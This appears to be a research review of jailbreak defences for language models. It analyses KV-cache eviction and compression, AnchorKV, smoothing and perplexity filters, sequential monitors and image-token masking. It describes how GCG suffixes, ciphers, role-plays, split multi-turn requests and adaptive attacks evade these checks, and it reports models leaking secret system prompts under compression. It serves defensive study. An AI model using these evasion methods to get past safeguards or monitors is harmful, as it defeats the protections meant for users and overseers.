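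The evidence on attention only partly supports RobustKV's assumption that the request's tokens rank below the other tokens in the same prompt. Hu and colleagues found that at the end of a GCG search on Gemma 2 9B, the request kept about 30% of the attention it gets when sent alone, but this figure doesn't show how the request ranks against the suffix. If a few suffix tokens take most of the attention, the rest of the suffix could rank even lower than the request, and RobustKV would evict that instead. The attack might still fail, since GCG suffixes are fragile, but only if the model then refused the request.

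### Tests of RobustKV

Jiang and Pan tested RobustKV on Llama-2-7B-Chat without harmful fine-tuning. They used plain harmful requests and three hand-written templates, and judged the answers with a separate moderation model.

| Prompt | Attack success with RobustKV |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.7% |
| Told to begin the answer with set words | 3.0% |
| Role-play | 1.3% |
| Told not to use refusal phrases | 5.2% |

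These rates are low, but Jiang and Pan don't report them without RobustKV, so the table doesn't show how much the defence contributed. Llama-2-7B-Chat is hard to jailbreak anyway. Qi and colleagues measured harmful answers to only 1.5% of plain requests on the same model with no defence. The table also contains no optimised suffixes, the attacks for which the argument about attention is strongest.

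Jiang and Pan's timings suggest that RobustKV adds little overhead, although they call it high. Adding it to two other defences raised the time per query from 4.64 to 4.99 seconds and from 4.59 to 4.91 seconds, or about 7% in each case. Accuracy on a news classification task fell by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, which they attribute to RobustKV evicting words that receive little attention but carry meaning, such as modifiers. News classification is an easy test because an article about football is still recognisable with a fifth of its words missing. Eviction could do more damage in a contract or a program, where losing a single "not" could reverse the meaning.

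An attacker who knows about RobustKV could try to keep the request out of the 20% of tokens that receive the least attention, which RobustKV evicts. Ni and Lao report that RobustKV's developers argue this creates a dilemma for the attacker, because a request that gets enough attention to survive eviction is also easier for the model to recognise and refuse. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a middle range in which the request survives and the model still complies. Raising the request above the bottom 20% may take little extra attention. The attacker could also add filler that receives even less attention than the request, so that RobustKV evicts the filler instead.

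Malicious content can also receive high attention from the start. *HijackKV* (2026) tested RobustKV against a different attack, which plants malicious entries in a cache that several users share. The attack still succeeded about 79% of the time when RobustKV evicted half of the cache.

### How memory-saving compression chooses tokens

Most eviction methods for saving memory use a similar ranking. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference*, describe the usual procedure. The system takes the last m tokens it has processed, often about 32, and looks up how much attention each of them pays to every earlier token i. It averages these weights and keeps the entries with the highest averages:

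S_i = (1/m) · Σ_j weight(j, i)

The compressor also keeps the entries of the recent tokens, whatever their score. In a suffix attack, these are the closing template tokens and some or all of the suffix. The compressor may therefore keep the suffix because of its position, even if the suffix receives little attention, and use attention from the suffix to decide how much of the request to keep.

The ranking is reliable only if the tokens that matter now also matter later. Feng and colleagues tested this while Llama-3.1-8B summarised a government report with half of its cache evicted. When they selected entries using the scores from one recent token, the retained half held 92% of the total importance on average over the rest of the answer, but only about a third at the worst step. Averaging the scores over 32 tokens didn't prevent these drops. This is a problem for RobustKV too, since a condition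 at the start of a harmless prompt may receive little attention until the model reaches the part of the answer that depends on it.

The jailbreak experiments use four compression methods, which discard information in different ways:

- SnapKV evicts low-scoring entries. Each attention head makes its own selection, so a token dropped at one head can remain at another.
- CAM merges the values of tokens it is about to evict into the entries it keeps.
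- KVQuant keeps every token but stores its entries at lower numerical precision.
- FastKV processes all tokens up to a middle layer, then passes only the highest-scoring ones to the later layers.

### GCG under compression

Ma and colleagues tested SnapKV, CAM and KVQuant on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. They generated the GCG suffixes on the uncompressed models and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. The sizes in the table are the numbers of cache entries kept.

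| Compression | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 86% |
| SnapKV, 32 entries | 16% | 76% |
| SnapKV, 64 entries | 30% | 80% |
| SnapKV, 128 entries | 32% | 80% |
| CAM, 32 entries | 32% | 36% |
| CAM, 64 entries | 18% | 32% |
| CAM, 128 entries | 16% | 74% |
| KVQuant, 4-bit | 36% | 68% |
| KVQuant, 8-bit | 44% | 80% |

With 50 prompts, a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. SnapKV's effect on Llama 2 is large enough to be real, at least at 32 entries. The drop on Vicuna from 86% to 76% is a difference of five prompts and could be chance.

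Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which is also the basis of RobustKV, is that the request receives little attention, so the compressor evicts it. The second, which they call gradient mismatch, is that GCG optimises the suffix for a model with a full cache, so the suffix may not work on a model that discards entries.

KVQuant's results support the second explanation. KVQuant evicts nothing, yet GCG's success on Llama 2 fell to 36% with 4-bit storage, close to the 30% and 32% with SnapKV's two larger caches. Small numerical changes can apparently break some suffixes. The researchers also optimised a suffix until its loss on the uncompressed model was about 0.6, which usually means that the attack works. With SnapKV, the model refused with "Sorry, I cannot". This suggests that the request was still readable and the suffix had stopped working, because a model that had lost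 the request would more likely ask what the user wanted or write something irrelevant.

The researchers also plotted the model's internal states. Harmful prompts lay close to harmless ones with SnapKV, but apart from them with the full cache. The researchers take this as evidence that eviction removes the harmful meaning. The plot does suggest that some information about harm is missing, but the model needs that same information to refuse. The plot can't show whether the model has also lost what it would need to write a harmful answer.

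The different results for Llama 2 and Vicuna may partly come from their system prompts. Llama 2's is about 75 words long, and Vicuna's is only 23. A cache of 32 entries therefore holds a much smaller share of a Llama 2 prompt than of a Vicuna prompt. For Vicuna, 128 entries may hold an entire GCG prompt, in which case SnapKV would have had nothing to evict. Comparing the models at the same percentage of tokens kept would have been fairer.

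If gradient mismatch is the main cause, the protection could disappear once attackers account for compression. GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, but it then measures the loss of each candidate prompt. An attacker could measure that loss with compression switched on. *HijackKV* provides some evidence that this works. Its attack also uses GCG, and including the target system's cache processing in the search raised success by up to 19%.

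### Encoded requests and nested scenarios

Compression had a stronger effect on encoded requests. Ma and colleagues tried three real encodings and Self Cipher, which asks the model to act as an expert in a secret code but leaves the text in plain language. The table compares a full cache with one that SnapKV has reduced to 10% of its entries.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
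| Caesar cipher | 42% → 40% | 82% → 10% | 54% → 22% | 92% → 22% |
| Self Cipher | 0% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 88% → 30% | 70% → 6% |
| Morse code | 12% → 4% | 54% → 0% | 10% → 2% | 34% → 0% |
| ASCII numbers | 14% → 14% | 24% → 0% | 10% → 12% | 4% → 2% |

For the real encodings, a simpler explanation than attention is that almost every character of an encoded request matters, so a model that loses most of the code can't decode it. Llama 2 is an odd exception with the Caesar cipher, where the attack's success rate barely changed even though SnapKV evicted nine tenths of the cache.

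The protection weakens quickly as the cache grows. With half of the entries kept, the Caesar cipher succeeded on 70% of requests against Vicuna and 78% against Qwen. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a task such as completing code, showed the same pattern. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 82% to 32% with 32 entries kept, but was 86% with 128.

The settings that stop these attacks also damage ordinary use. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested six compression methods on knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming and safety. Performance was stable while more than 40% of the cache remained. Below that, arithmetic, programming and safety declined most sharply. Arithmetic accuracy fell from about 0.75 to below 0.5 when less than 20% of the cache remained. Performance fell more when prompts had fewer worked examples, probably because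 each example mattered more.

SnapKV is therefore likely to give little protection against encoded requests when an operator keeps half of the cache to save memory. Keeping a tenth may give some protection, but it makes the model much worse. RobustKV typically keeps 80%, well inside the stable range, which is reassuring for harmless prompts, although the 40% threshold comes from other methods and may not apply exactly to RobustKV.

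### Merging entries and in-context attacks

CAM had the opposite effect on in-context attacks. With a full cache, Llama 2 resisted all 50 attacks. With CAM, the success rate rose to between 20% and 34%, depending on the cache size. The 34% that Ma and colleagues emphasise is the highest of six results, and there was no clear trend with size. Even 20% means ten successful attacks, which is very unlikely to be chance. On Vicuna, the rate rose from 50% to as much as 74%. The rates on Mistral and Qwen changed little.

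The success rate on Llama 2 stayed at 0% with SnapKV and KVQuant, so the problem comes from merging rather than from compression in general. The researchers traced it to the first layers, where CAM added the values of many tokens into a few entries. Merging only in the first layer gave a success rate of 6%, and merging in the first two gave 34%, the same as the highest rate with full CAM. The model's internal states for harmful prompts also moved away from the refusal direction and overlapped with those for harmless prompts.

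CAM damaged Llama 2's ability to answer questions as well as its safety. With 1,024 entries, the model's score fell from 20.18 to 0.88 on questions about scientific papers, and from 31.25 to 2.00 on questions that require several documents. These tests used long documents, so the damage may be smaller on a short jailbreak prompt, but it still makes CAM's apparent successes on Llama 2 hard to interpret. For instance, the Caesar cipher's success rate fell from 42% to between 2% and 4%, but a model this impaired might also fail to decode a harmless message.

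To correct the problem, Ma and colleagues developed Safe-CAM, which makes each attention head less likely to merge the more often it has already done so:

P = P_base / (1 + 0.1 · n)

P_base is CAM's original probability of merging, and n is the number of merges the head has made. The probability falls to half of P_base after ten merges and to a tenth after 90. Heads that rarely merge are almost unaffected.

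Safe-CAM brought the success rate of in-context attacks on Llama 2 back to 0%, although with only 50 attempts the true rate could be as high as about 6%. It also restored most of the lost ability, with scores of 18.92 and 26.23 on the two question-answering tasks. Because it only returns Llama 2 to the safety it had before compression, Safe-CAM is better understood as a repair to CAM than as a defence against jailbreaks.

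### FastKV and the loss of refusals

Ni and Lao found that compressing the cache with FastKV raised AdvPrompter's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 29.9% to 63.2%. AdvPrompter had prepared its attack prompts on a different model, Mistral NeMo. The results with and without FastKV barely overlapped across ten random seeds, so random variation is unlikely to explain the rise. When AdvPrompter prepared its prompts on the target model, the average rate rose only from 44.0% to 50.6%.

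Like Ma and colleagues, Ni and Lao believe that the compressor evicts the harmful words, but they conclude that too little evidence of harm then remains for the later layers to trigger a refusal. They suggest that prompts prepared on another model spread the harmful content over more tokens, which would make these prompts more sensitive to eviction.

They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which weakens this evidence. They also report that compressed models sometimes give formulaic replies unrelated to the user's question, such as lists of mental-health resources, which would count as successes if they contained no refusal phrase. FastKV clearly made refusals less common, but some of the extra "successes" may have been harmless or useless.

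### AnchorKV's harm direction and penalty

AnchorKV, the defence Ni and Lao propose, changes which tokens FastKV keeps. It first finds a "harm direction" in the model's key vectors, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. To find this direction, Ni and Lao took 312 harmful requests from AdvBench and had another model rewrite each with the same structure but a harmless purpose. For example, a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities became one for a script that finds and patches them. For each attention head at layer 15, they averaged the keys over each prompt, then subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones.

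A token's harm score h_t is the projection of its keys onto this direction, averaged over the heads. On 104 unseen harmful prompts and 104 harmless ones, a prompt's average score separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.996. The test and training prompts came from the same collection and the same rewriting process, so the direction may work less well on other kinds of harmful text.

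AnchorKV then lowers the importance of tokens with high harm scores:

score_t = a_t − λ · ā · max(h_t − θ, 0)

Here a_t is FastKV's attention-based importance for token t, ā is the average importance, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The threshold θ, about −0.99, is halfway between the typical scores of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a token has average importance and a harm score 0.1 above the threshold. With λ = 10, the penalty equals ā, so the token's score falls to zero and AnchorKV will probably drop it. With λ = 0, AnchorKV is identical to FastKV.

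The penalty doesn't apply to the first four tokens, which often act as attention sinks, or to the 30% of tokens with the highest importance. The second exemption can't work as described if FastKV keeps only 25% of the tokens. In a 100-token prompt where FastKV always keeps the last eight, it chooses 17 more by score. The 28 exempt tokens already have the highest scores and the penalty can only lower the others, so all 17 would come from the exempt group, whatever the value of λ. The published results vary greatly with λ, so the experiments must have used a smaller exemption or kept more tokens. Anyone implementing AnchorKV would need to check the code to find out which.

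Ni and Lao report the following success rates for AdvPrompter, along with average scores on LongBench, a set of 16 tasks with long inputs:

| Penalty strength λ | Attack success | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

The attack success rate stayed between 0.13 and 0.17 for λ between 1 and 30, so an operator doesn't need to tune the penalty precisely. The loss in quality is also small. An uncompressed model scores 49.23, and FastKV alone lowers that by 1.59 points. The safety results come from a single random seed, but the drop from 0.68 to 0.13 is far too large to be noise on about 100 prompts.

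With a very strong penalty, the success rate rises again and eventually exceeds FastKV's. Ni and Lao attribute this to the loss of ordinary content, which leaves the model with a poor summary of the prompt and leads to formulaic replies. If so, many of these "successes" may not be harmful answers, because the judge only checks for refusal phrases. The quality results support the first part of the explanation. At λ = 300, the score on one code-completion task fell from 60.00 to 43.60.

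AnchorKV's success is also hard to reconcile with Ni and Lao's explanation of why FastKV fails. They argue that FastKV makes the model less safe by evicting harmful words, yet AnchorKV evicts more of these words and the model refuses more often. The model may still refuse under AnchorKV because all tokens take part in the first layers, where the closing template tokens can attend to the whole request and carry a signal of harm into later layers, even after AnchorKV drops the request's words. But the same would be true of FastKV, so this can't explain why only FastKV reduces refusals. Recording which tokens each method drops from the same prompts would help to resolve this.

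### Whether eviction stops the attack or the refusal

According to Ma and colleagues, an attack fails when the model loses the request. According to Ni and Lao, losing the request is what lets an attack succeed. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ma and colleagues | Ni and Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | GCG | AdvPrompter |
| Model | Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Compressor | SnapKV | FastKV |
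| Amount kept | 32 to 128 entries per head | 25% of tokens in later layers |
| Success means | Top score from a language model | No refusal phrase |
| Change in success rate | 54% to 16–32% on Llama 2 | 29.9% to 63.2% with transfer |

Neither paper tests the other's combination of attack and compressor, so any explanation for their conflicting results is an inference. Part of the conflict could come from how they judge whether an attack succeeded. If a compressed model loses the request and rambles, Ma and colleagues count the attack as a failure, while Ni and Lao count it as a success.

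A GCG suffix depends on exact tokens, and KVQuant's results suggest that it can stop working even when the request is intact. AdvPrompter's fluent prompts may still work after losing some words. Compression could therefore disable a GCG suffix before it weakens the model's refusals, whereas with a fluent prompt the refusals could weaken first.

When tokens are dropped could also matter. SnapKV normally compresses the cache after the model has read the whole prompt with full attention, so the first word of the answer is the same as it would be without compression. FastKV drops tokens partway through the layers, before the model chooses that word. Since the opening words largely determine whether a model refuses, FastKV has more chance to turn a refusal into compliance. With SnapKV, the model may agree to help and then lose track of the request. SnapKV did not make in-context attacks on Llama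 2 more successful at any cache size, which fits this explanation, but Llama 2 may have resisted those attacks too strongly for SnapKV to make a difference.

The amount evicted may also matter. Light eviction might change little, moderate eviction might remove the grounds for refusal but leave enough of the request to answer, and heavy eviction might remove both. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, found this pattern in a related problem. They gave models a system prompt that included an instruction to keep it secret, compressed the prompt's cache, and asked the models to reveal the prompt. With light compression, the models mostly kept it secret. With more, they ignored the instruction and leaked it. With very heavy compression, they leaked less because they no longer had the text.

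Jailbreaks could follow the same curve, but Ma and colleagues' data don't clearly show this. In the SnapKV results for encoded requests, the largest rise above the full-cache rate is eight percentage points, or four prompts. A direct test would use one model and one attack, vary the share of tokens kept from 100% to 10%, and count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies separately. Counting irrelevant replies is essential because it would show whether the model had lost the request or stopped refusing it.

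RobustKV needs this test too. It recomputes the cache, so evicted words are missing from every layer before the answer begins. The model could therefore miss a reason to refuse, as Ni and Lao believe happens with FastKV. This is less likely because RobustKV evicts only about 20% of the tokens, but in the 60-token example the model still had half of the request. It might be able to guess what the user wants from that half without recognising the harm.

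Operators who compress the cache only to save memory should run their safety tests with compression on, at their production settings. They can also protect the most important instructions. Chen and colleagues found that the methods they tested often evicted far more of one instruction than of another, and that keeping chosen words or evicting similar shares of each instruction reduced leakage with little loss elsewhere. A guard model that reads the prompt before compression is unaffected because it sees every word.

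## Attacks that leave nothing to remove

A GCG suffix occupies its own stretch of the prompt, so a defence can delete, scramble or evict it. A role-play attack has no separate part to remove because the story and the harmful request work together, and cutting a few sentences usually leaves enough of both for the attack to work. In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested how this affects six existing defences. They wrote down what each defence assumes about an attack and, before looking at the results, predicted what would happen if the assumption were false.

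- SmoothLLM assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack.
- Erase-and-check assumes that cutting text from the end leaves a request that the safety filter recognises as harmful.
- Perplexity filters assume that the attack is more surprising than ordinary text.
- Semantic Smoothing has the model answer several rewritten versions of the prompt, such as paraphrases and summaries, and takes a vote. It assumes that a rewrite can keep the meaning and still break the attack.
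- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and votes over seven such copies. It assumes that the attack gets lost in the process and the meaning doesn't.
- Sequential monitors check a conversation after every turn. They assume that a harmful conversation looks increasingly suspicious before the harm is done.

A role-play prompt violates the first five assumptions. It still works with a few typos, reads like ordinary text, and remains a role-play when paraphrased. When a model fills the gaps in a partly hidden description of a character, the most natural result is the original description.

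### Results on role-plays and other semantic jailbreaks

The audit used 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub. None was written to defeat a particular defence. The six open models have 14 to 35 billion parameters, and a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates for single prompts:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Self-Denoised | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity |
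|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 32% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 28% | 62.5% | 52% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 10.66% | 16.00% | 11.53% |

No defence helped consistently. The means also differ by very little. Erase-and-check's improvement over no defence amounts to one conversation in 600.

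The four models at 0% had no room to improve, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show a benefit from a defence. Averaged over those two, the attack success rate was 40% with no defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM, 47.3% with Semantic Smoothing, 32% with Self-Denoised Smoothing, and 31.5% with both erase-and-check and the perplexity filter. But the perplexity filter never flagged a prompt, yet it appears to have helped as much as erase-and-check, which suggests that much of the variation in the table has nothing to do with the defences.

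Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing is the only improvement that looks too large to be chance. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding tokens sometimes removes enough of the role-play for Granite to refuse. But Phi-4's figure rose from 24% to 36% under the same defence, and 43 of the defence's 600 conversations ended in software errors.

The four perfect scores also call for some caution. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expect publicly circulated prompts to work less well when copied word for word, because developers patch models against them. A model that refuses 100 known prompts may still accept a new role-play built on the same idea.

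### Why some success rates rose

DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, although a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model comply with one. The researchers must have generated new answers for each defence, or at least judged the old ones again. If they had only struck out the blocked answers from the undefended run, neither rate could have risen.

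The perplexity column is therefore close to a second undefended run, and it shows how much results can change between runs. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% undefended to 11% with the perplexity filter. The audit's significance test gives p ≈ 0.016 for that drop. It gives p ≈ 0.03 for the rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM, the audit's main example of a defence doing harm. SmoothLLM may have made Phi-4 less safe, but the evidence for that is no stronger than the evidence that a detector that flagged nothing made it safer.

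Random variation in the answers can't easily explain DeepSeek's 11%. If the true rate were the same in both runs, a gap as large as 0 against 11 in 100 prompts would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. Something else probably differed, such as the generation settings or the version of the prompt. Running the undefended condition several times, with the same settings as each defence, would have shown how large a change must be to count as evidence of a defence's effect.

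Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's random characters spoil the wording that Phi-4's refusal training relied on, while leaving the story readable. They predict that more noise would widen the gap, but didn't test this. The vote could also raise the success rate by itself. If Phi-4 complies with a prompt 70% of the time, at least six of ten copies will give a harmful answer about 85% of the time, so voting makes this jailbreak more reliable. For a prompt that works 30% of the time, a harmful majority would occur only about 5% of the time. The overall effect depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the test set.

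Judges make mistakes as well. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and role-plays, templates and structured wrappers were among the most effective attacks. But three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The paper's possible explanations include models refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak and errors by the language-model judges, which tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak could also explain why four models in the audit refused everything.

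### What erase-and-check missed

Erase-and-check had a success rate of 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, or about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average. Pratap and colleagues take the constant rate as proof that the attack doesn't depend on any one stretch of the prompt. The rate is 79 of 600 conversations in each case. Given how much the other results varied, three fresh sets of answers would be unlikely to all produce exactly 79 successes. The researchers probably generated one set of answers and reused it, so the three rates would count as only one observation.

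The safety filter's decisions are more informative. For 84.28% of the records, every shortened version counted as safe, and for the rest every version counted as unsafe. Erasing therefore never exposed a harmful request that the filter had missed in the full prompt. This fits the prediction that a role-play has no removable part, but it also shows that the filter failed to flag most of these prompts at any length. Erase-and-check always checks the full prompt too, so a filter that could detect harmful role-plays would have blocked them with nothing erased.

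The audit counts 91 missed jailbreaks among the 283 records in which every version was unsafe. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, erase-and-check should have blocked all 283, since one flagged version is enough to block a prompt. Removing those 91 would lower the success rate from 13.16% to about 8.1%. If "unsafe" means something else, the audit doesn't define it.

### The perplexity filter and the 803 records

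The perplexity test produced 3,000 records, one for each combination of 100 prompts, six models and five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks. The attacks scored at or below the range of harmless text, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block most ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas had the same problem with human-written jailbreaks. The conclusion from this test doesn't depend on small differences between runs.

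The audit adds that another 803 records "get filtered through the token-ratio heuristic without any above-threshold signal". There were only 100 prompts, so these records are not separate prompts. The quotation could mean that this second rule blocked the records or that it let them through, and the audit never defines the rule.

If the rule blocked these 803 records, the filter stopped about a quarter of the records even though its detector never fired. That might explain some of Phi-4's drop to 11%, but not Gemma's rise. A rule that scored only the prompt's text, with one scoring model, would give the same result for all six target models, so the total would be a multiple of six. Since 803 isn't, either the rule depended on the target model or its answer, or some records are missing. Until someone checks the released code, the 803 records shouldn't be counted as detections or misses.

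### Requests split over several turns

In a split request, a defence that reads one message at a time has nothing to find, however well it works.

Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each model with a sequential monitor in place. The monitor keeps the same kind of running sum of suspicion as CPD Online, but updates it once per turn instead of once per token.

| Model | Single prompt, no defence | Split request, monitored | Conversations with an alarm |
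|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 0% | 5.0% | 0.6% |

Overall, 42.1% of the conversations ended in a harmful answer. The audit's main table lists this as 28.8 percentage points above the undefended rate of 13.33%, but that baseline comes from single prompts. The researchers ran no split requests without the monitor, so the 42.1% measures the attack's success but not the monitor's effect. The models also ranked differently on split requests than on single prompts. DeepSeek refused all 100 single prompts but gave harmful answers in three quarters of the split conversations, so a team that tests only single prompts could badly misjudge a model.

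This monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks. Even if every alarm had stopped the conversation in time, the success rate would have fallen only from 42.1% to 37.0%.

The monitor also raised 523 alarms in the other 3,474 conversations, which the audit reports as a false-positive rate of 15.1%. But these conversations were apparently failed attacks, in which an alarm is correct, so the rate doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless users.

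The result is also weaker evidence about the published monitor than it may seem. The monitor's developers reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark. They hadn't specified a running sum, which the auditors chose themselves. The audit used a keyword scorer for half of its conversations and a language model for the other half, and its results combine the two. A keyword scorer would almost certainly miss politely worded requests, so the results for the language-model half could be considerably better than the average.

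### Examples and codes inside the prompt

An in-context attack contains removable text, because the request would still be complete without the examples, but the examples are hard to find. Each can read like ordinary conversation, and there may be hundreds of them, which is far more text than the 20 or 30 tokens that erase-and-check can practically remove. None of the deletion filters has a published result on these attacks alone, and in the cache-compression tests, merging entries could make the attacks more successful.

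In an encoded attack, the odd-looking text is the request itself. Deleting such text would stop the attack, but it would also remove code or data from harmless questions. Windowed perplexity would probably flag many ciphers because they look like gibberish, although the researchers discussed here have not measured this. Compression has stopped encoded requests mainly at settings that also damage ordinary answers.

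### RobustKV after harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an interface and then run the fine-tuned model on the company's servers. A customer can use this to remove the model's refusals, and the prompt then needs no attack text. Jiang and Pan tested whether RobustKV helps in this case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 news classification examples and 100 harmful examples.

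They report the fine-tuned model's results with and without RobustKV in separate places. Side by side, the attack success rates are:

| Prompt | RobustKV, before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no RobustKV | Fine-tuned, with RobustKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.7% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
| Told to begin the answer with set words | 3.0% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Role-play | 1.3% | 72.9% | 31.7% |
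| Told not to use refusal phrases | 5.2% | 66.9% | 62.5% |

RobustKV lost most of its apparent protection. Jiang and Pan attribute this to fine-tuning, which they say teaches the model to attend strongly to harmful words and so keeps those words out of the lowest-ranked 20% that RobustKV evicts. They give an example of a harmful question that mostly survived eviction, but report no measurements of how the ranking changed.

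A simpler explanation is that the low attack success rates under RobustKV before fine-tuning may be due more to the model's own refusals than to eviction. Once fine-tuning removes those refusals, RobustKV has to evict enough of the request to make it unanswerable, and evicting a fifth of the tokens often won't do that, even if the ranking is unchanged. Comparing the rank of the request's words before and after fine-tuning would distinguish between the two explanations.

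RobustKV helped most against the role-play prompt, which is surprising because Ni and Lao warned that role-plays might defeat it by drawing attention to the harmful words. The length of the added text can't fully explain this, because RobustKV barely affected the template that forbids refusal phrases, which is even longer. The same pattern appeared when Jiang and Pan combined RobustKV with RepNoise, a training method meant to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. The success rate of role-plays fell from 25.7% to 5.9%, while that of prompts forbidding refusal phrases fell only from 67.6% to 56.6%. One template of each kind isn't enough to show why the results differ.

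Jiang and Pan's own defence, MetaDefense, trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful, and later whether its own partial answer is. After the same fine-tuning, attack success rates were between 0.0% and 2.8%. MetaDefense relies on what the text means, so it doesn't need the attack to be in a particular place.

### Suppressing the tokens of an adversarial image

An adversarial image can look normal and leave the prompt's text unchanged, so a text filter has nothing to examine. But the model turns the image into tokens, which can be removed. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) replaced a small, moving window of image tokens with zeros and measured how often the attack still worked. This made no difference at most positions, but the success rate collapsed at a few narrow ones. The attack was spread over the whole image but depended on a small share of its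 tokens, which makes it more like a GCG suffix than a role-play.

Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, finds those tokens without trying every window. It gives each image token j a score:

s_j = ‖ ∇_{e_j} ‖h‖ ‖

Here e_j is the vector for image token j, and h is the internal vector from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The score measures how much a small change to the token would change the length of h. The defence sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero before the model answers.

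An attacker can choose a harmful answer that starts with the same word as the normal one, in which case the probability of the first word, the more obvious score to use, reveals little about the attack. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score ranks tokens in nearly the same order as the full harmful answer would. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the push towards the rest of the harmful answer points in the same direction as h. In a test where the first words matched, 24.55% of attacks still succeeded with their score, compared with 30.91% with the first-word probability.

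| Attack | No defence | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image, four limits on the pixel changes | 68–97% | 0–0.9% |
| Altered image and text, BAP | 30.9% | 20.9% |
| Altered image and text, UMK | 98.2% | 24.6% |
| Altered image and text, JPS | 99.1% | 10.0% |
| Attacker knows the defence, smaller pixel changes | 82.7% | 19.1% |
| Attacker knows the defence, larger pixel changes | 68.2% | 31.8% |

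The last two rows give the better of two adaptive attacks. A third adaptive attack never got started, because its optimisation didn't converge.

The method works very well when the attack is entirely in the pixels, but less well when the text carries part of it, as one would expect from a defence that doesn't change the text. CIDER, which checks the image and text against each other, stopped every UMK attack and let only 4.55% of JPS attacks succeed. But when attackers could alter the image's pixels without limit, 94.55% of attacks still succeeded.

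The defence makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, although Zhang and colleagues describe this effect as virtually nil. In their own later figures, Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On a test of tiny details in large pictures, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Each answer took slightly longer, at 3.50 seconds instead of 3.28. Zhang and colleagues didn't test pictures that show a harmful request as readable text. These pictures work through the meaning of the text, which would probably still be legible after 5% of the tokens were removed.

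### How much suffix attacks matter now

Suffixes are still a concern for anyone who runs an open model, because an attacker can download the same weights and compute the gradients that GCG needs. In Eddoubi and colleagues' 2026 tests, suffixes still worked more than half the time on average. Public tests of closed frontier models in 2026 mostly measured other attacks.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four such models on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They tried combinations of 67 simple techniques, including role-plays, unfinished documents, false authority, encodings and planted examples. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas.

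| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The researchers left out GCG and every other method that searches against a live target, because these are often more complex and expensive. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore don't show that those models resist optimised attacks. But an attacker would have little reason to use a suffix against Grok or Gemini, since combinations of ready-made techniques work so often on them.

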